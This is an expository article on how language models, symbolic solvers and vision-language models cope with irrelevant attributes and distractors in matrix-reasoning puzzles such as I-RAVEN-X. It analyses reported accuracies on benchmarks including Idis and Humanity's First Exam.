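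## Language models and symbolic solvers given irrelevant attributes

Replacing a puzzle's pictures with attribute values also allows solvers that cannot process images to work on it. Large language models can attempt the puzzle as text, usually without training on matrix puzzles. Symbolic solvers can search for rules over a fixed list of named attributes.

### Turning a puzzle into text

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes an early version of the idea, which replaced the pictures with matrices of digits. This arguably preserves the relations a solver has to find. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues did the same with I-RAVEN puzzles that have one object in the centre. They took the numbers for each object's shape, size and colour from the dataset's files and gave them to a language model.

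In one example from Hersche and colleagues, the colours are 8, 2, 6 in the top row and 1, 0, 1 in the middle row, and the bottom row starts with 8, 7. The third value is the first minus the second, so the missing colour is 1. GPT-4 answered 6, which continues 8, 7 as a progression but does not follow the rule in the other two rows. Of the 68 GPT-4 errors they analysed, 32 could have come from a rule that fits only part of the matrix.

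GPT-4's score depended heavily on the question format. It scored 46.8% when it was given all three attributes and had to pick from eight choices, 74.8% when it only had to predict the missing values and a program picked the closest choice, and 91.4% when it was asked about each attribute separately. Separate questions remove a kind of distraction because each attribute, though needed to solve the puzzle, is irrelevant to the rules on the other two.

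The conversion to text also makes the task easier by omitting the object's angle, which the model would otherwise have to identify as irrelevant. Hersche and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the attributes filters out irrelevant ones as well as removing perception errors. A high score on such text is therefore no evidence that a model can ignore distracting attributes.

Text versions can have shortcuts too. Hersche and colleagues avoided the 2×2 and 3×3 grids because earlier work found that GPT-3 stayed accurate on them when given only the bottom row of the matrix. A context-blind test would miss this shortcut because the model still needs the bottom row.

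### How I-RAVEN-X restores the noise

*I-RAVEN-X*, published in October 2025, adds irrelevant attributes to the text. Its puzzles have three rows of ten panels, and each attribute can take up to 1,000 values. Shape, size and colour follow I-RAVEN's rules, and the answer sets use I-RAVEN's method. The program can add up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values to every panel.

With all ten irrelevant attributes, each panel is a list of 13 numbers. The 29 context panels contain 377 numbers, of which only 87 matter. The answer choices also have random values for the irrelevant attributes, so these do not help to identify the answer.

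These attributes distract differently from PGM's. In PGM, three random shades out of ten often rise along a row by chance. Here, ten random values out of 1,000 will practically never stay constant or rise in equal steps, but two of the real rules also produce rows that look random. Under the rule that extends "distribute three" to ten panels, each row contains the same ten unrelated values in a shifted order. Under the arithmetic rule, the value at one end of the row is the sum of the other nine. A solver therefore has to check every random-looking attribute for these patterns.

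I-RAVEN-X can also make the values uncertain, to imitate an imperfect vision system. Instead of 917, for example, the text might list 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53 and 918 with 0.26. The true value gets a random probability above a set minimum, and its two neighbours share the rest. The minimum is always above 0.5, so a solver could recover the original puzzle by keeping the most probable value of each set.

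The table shows the percentage accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 on 500 puzzles with the full range of 1,000 values. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

| Irrelevant attributes | Minimum probability of the true value | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| 1 | Certain | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| 3 | Certain | 75.6 | 80.2 |
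| 5 | Certain | 71.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | Certain | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Adding ten irrelevant attributes lowered o3-mini's score by 11.2 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. R1's score fell by 5.8 points, just over twice the standard error, and its small rises and falls between one and ten attributes could be noise.

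### Why arithmetic suffers most

Most of R1's loss seems to come from a single rule. With I-RAVEN's balanced answer sets, a solver that guesses an attribute is right half the time. The generator picks among the four rules with equal probability, except that arithmetic never applies to shape. If a solver gets a fraction *a* of the arithmetic attributes right and makes no other mistakes, its expected accuracy is

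accuracy = (3/4 + *a*/4)²

R1's reported arithmetic accuracy fell from 65.8% without irrelevant attributes to 53.6% with ten. From these figures, the formula gives scores of 83.6% and 78.1%, close to the actual 82.8% and 77.0%. R1 therefore still handled the other rules almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on arithmetic. For o3-mini with ten irrelevant attributes, the formula gives 74.6%, about five points above the actual score, so o3-mini must also have made more mistakes on other rules.

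This calculation assumes that the reported arithmetic accuracy is based on the answer the model picked. If so, the paper's comparison with ordinary language models is misleading. GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy on the same range was only 8.4%, but it had to predict the values freely, and a guess among 1,000 values is almost never right. The reasoning models picked from a list of answers, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy on whole puzzles was 76.6%, a few points below theirs, though it was helped by a separate question for each attribute and seven attempts at each.

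### When both kinds of noise are present

Uncertain values alone hurt R1 more than o3-mini. Combining them with irrelevant attributes was far worse for both models. o3-mini scored 17.0% and R1 about 23%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. If the two separate losses had added up, the scores would have been 64.4% and 57.2%. Arithmetic errors can't explain scores this low, because a solver that guessed only the attributes governed by arithmetic rules would still score 76.6%.

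*I-RAVEN-X* suggests that the models may struggle with complex prompts or with tracking several uncertain values at once. o3-mini's limit of 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle may also have contributed to its fall in performance, since it used 18,482 on average. If the model gave no readable answer, the program counted that as a vote for the first choice. R1 averaged only 7,147 tokens, so the limit is unlikely to explain its fall.

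The experiment does not separate the effect of random variation from that of prompt length. Extra attributes make the prompt longer even if they are easy to ignore. Adding ten attributes that stay constant throughout the puzzle would lengthen the prompt by almost as much without adding noise, and would show how much of the drop in performance comes from length and how much from random variation.

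### Evidence from later models

o3-mini and R1 date from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. No one seems to have published I-RAVEN-X scores for 2026 models, so the collapse under combined noise is not evidence about what current models can do.

The closest later evidence comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 140 picture puzzles from RAVEN and 200 matrices of text strings. In the text matrices, one rule governs the rows and another the columns. For example, the strings might get longer along a row, while every string in a column starts with a digit. The remaining characters can vary, so the solver has to work out which properties matter.

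GPT-5 solved 54.0% of the text matrices when it chose among eight strings and 60.5% when it wrote its own. Nine people averaged 43.0% and 44.4%, respectively, on smaller samples. Hints about possible patterns had no significant effect on the models' performance on average. Haznitrama and colleagues take this to mean that the models struggle with the reasoning itself rather than with knowing which patterns to consider. But the study has no version in which the irrelevant characters stay constant, so it cannot measure how much they lower accuracy.

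Its answer sets may also share a fault with those of the original RAVEN, because the program makes the wrong strings by altering the correct one. Four models did better on the multiple-choice version when the researchers switched off their written reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the wrong choices confuse a model that reasons at length. Models that answer without written reasoning may also tend to pick the string most like the others, which would often be correct. Testing the models on the choices alone would help decide between these explanations.

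The models did worse on pictures than on text, while people did much better on pictures. The two formats used different puzzles, so the gap does not measure perception alone. But the models' reasoning sometimes described visual features that were not there.

### Symbolic solvers

A symbolic solver starts with a list of attributes and looks for a rule governing each one. *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes PrAE, a solver that combines this approach with a neural network that processes the pictures. PrAE moves a window across each panel and estimates the probability that the window contains an object, along with the probabilities of the object's possible shapes, sizes and colours. It uses these estimates to calculate probabilities for the number, position, shape, size and colour of the objects in the panel.

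PrAE then weighs every possible rule *r* on each attribute:

*P*(*r*) ∝ Σ *P*₁(*v*₁) × *P*₂(*v*₂) × … × *P*₈(*v*₈)

The sum covers all combinations of eight values that obey the rule, and *P*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ) is the probability that panel *i* has value *v*ᵢ.

Suppose the top row has one, two and three objects, the middle row has one, three and four, and the bottom row starts with one and two. The network gives the correct count a probability of 1 in every panel except the third, where it gives three objects 0.8 and four objects 0.2. Addition gets a weight of 0.8, because it fits only if the third panel has three objects. Progression gets zero, because 1, 3, 4 does not rise in equal steps. PrAE applies addition to the bottom row and predicts three objects. It makes a prediction for each of the five attributes in this way, then picks the answer choice whose probabilities have the smallest total difference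 from those predictions.

PrAE searches for a rule on each attribute separately, so a random colour cannot disturb the search for a rule on number. But because PrAE assumes that every attribute on its list follows a rule, it would still select one for the random colour, and the resulting prediction would count as much as the others in the final choice. Distracting attributes can therefore affect the answer unless someone leaves them off the list.

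Two later solvers, ALANS and NVSA, changed other parts of this design. According to Say Eren and colleagues, PrAE needs rule labels for training, whereas ALANS does not need them and works out each puzzle's rules through algebra. *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning* (2021), which introduced ALANS, reports that it still made errors when given perfect descriptions of the pictures, so its errors came partly from its reasoning. NVSA represents attribute values as long vectors, which reduces the computation needed to search for rules.

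### How ARLC learns its rules

ARLC, which Hersche and colleagues compared with the language models, also uses vectors but learns the rules from examples. It is a successor to Learn-VRF, the solver that transferred progressions from one attribute to another in the tests of held-out rules. Each vector has four blocks of 256 numbers, and each block contains a single 1. If that 1 is at position 10 of a block for the value 1, it is at position 30 for the value 3 and position 50 for the value 5. Combining the vectors for 3 and 5 adds their positions, which gives 80, the position for 8. Reversing the operation subtracts one value from another.

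ARLC represents an uncertain value as a weighted mixture. If the value in the first panel is 3 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, adding 5 gives 8 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. ARLC can compute both results in one step, without writing them out in turn as a language model would.

Every rule has the same form:

missing value = (sum of up to six panels) − (sum of up to six panels)

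Training determines which panels go into each sum. For "distribute three", one solution is to add up the top row and subtract the two known panels of the bottom row. If the top row is 4, 7, 2 and the bottom row starts with 7, 2, the missing value is 13 − 9 = 4. ARLC tests each learned rule on the top two rows, where the third panel is known, and gives more weight to the rules that fit.

The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on puzzles with one object per panel. None of them have irrelevant attributes.

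| Solver | I-RAVEN, 3×3 | I-RAVEN-X, 3×10 with 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| ARLC, learned rules | 98.6 | 82.8 |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 99.6 | 99.7 |

Hersche and colleagues also list accuracies of 83.8% for PrAE and 99.8% for NVSA on the 3×3 puzzles. ARLC's learned version has only 480 trainable parameters. On the larger puzzles, its average accuracy was no higher than R1's, but it made different errors. It got 95.3% of the arithmetic attributes right, so most of its failures must have involved other rules.

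These scores do not show how ARLC handles noise, but its design may offer some protection. No rule should predict a random attribute well in the top two rows, so ARLC would give all the rules similar weights and blend their predictions. The blend should not closely match any one answer choice, which would limit the attribute's influence on the answer. An explicit test of whether an attribute follows any rule would discard random attributes more reliably.

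### Declaring the attributes in advance

Say Eren and colleagues object that the attributes and rules of symbolic solvers are usually "declared rather than discovered". This restricts the solvers to datasets where someone can list the attributes and rules. The list also does part of the solver's task, and Mondal and colleagues raised much the same objection to the structure built into SCL and MRNet.

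Zhang and colleagues argue that separating perception from reasoning lets researchers inspect the inferred rules and replace either part without rebuilding the other. PrAE also does not need labels for the attributes in each picture, although its designers must specify in advance which attributes exist.

A fixed list of attributes that omits the angle of the objects is enough for RAVEN, but no fixed list could exclude the noise in PGM, because the relevant attributes change from puzzle to puzzle. ARLC's high scores are good evidence that it can apply and combine rules once it has the right attributes, but weaker evidence that it could find those attributes in a cluttered picture.

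### Distractors in photographs and diagrams

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, must identify what is relevant in a picture without being told. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, a November 2025 study, tested this with the Idis dataset. In one part, the model classifies the main object in a photograph as one of nine types, such as a bird or a vehicle. In the other, it solves mathematical problems with diagrams, but neither part is a matrix test.

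The researchers started with 4,050 photographs of single objects and used an image generator to add one to four other objects to each. Some of the added objects fit the correct class, such as a birdcage next to a bird. Others suggest a different class, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle, or have no strong link to any class, such as a television. People checked that the edited pictures still contained the original object.

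A television is close to a distracting attribute, since it isn't associated with any answer. A birdcage is more like the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans, because cages and birds tend to appear together and a model may have learned to use one as a sign of the other. The results on photographs fit this distinction, since objects that suggested the wrong class reduced accuracy the most, while those that fitted the right class reduced it little or not at all. The drop can't be due to the edited pictures' higher resolution, because the pictures with fitting objects were edited in the same way.

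The researchers tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding objects to a picture lowered the models' accuracy without making their written reasoning much longer, whereas irrelevant sentences in a mathematical problem both lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning. Output also grew with irrelevant text in I-RAVEN-X, where o3-mini's average rose from 7,209 tokens without irrelevant attributes to 13,709 with ten.

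The researchers then counted the visual attributes that each model mentioned in its reasoning. The total stayed about the same as they added objects, but a growing share described the distractors. For one model, Qwen3-VL, accuracy on photographs with misleading objects was above 97% when less than 20% of the attributes it mentioned described distractors, and close to zero when more than half did.

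The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction. A model that has already mistaken the birdcage for the subject of the picture will describe it. To test whether the written attributes affect the answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to some of them while it produced its final answer. Accuracy rose when they blocked the words about distractors and fell when they blocked those about the main object. The answer therefore depends partly on what the model has written, although this does not explain why the model wrote about the distractors.

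Telling the models to identify the main object and reason only from its attributes reduced the share of distractor attributes. It raised accuracy by just 0.5 to 1.2 points on the photographs, but by 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background can suggest the wrong kind of bird. Such an instruction evidently helps, but a model still has to recognise which objects are irrelevant.

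### The visual ability of current models

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the Idis study. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

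Humanity's First Exam is not a matrix test either, and its analogy category contains no questions. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so its error rates do not apply to pictures in general. The exam is still relevant to matrix puzzles, because a solver has to read eight context panels and up to eight choices correctly before a rule is useful. Occasional perception mistakes could therefore lower accuracy even if the model reasoned perfectly and ignored every distracting attribute.

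Models score much lower on other visual tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes only questions that people can solve, and it was checked for shortcuts that would reveal the answer without the picture. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. GPT-5.5 is older than the current leaders, so that gap may have narrowed. Even so, scores vary so much across these tests that it is risky to use a current model's results on any one of them to predict how well it would read a matrix puzzle.
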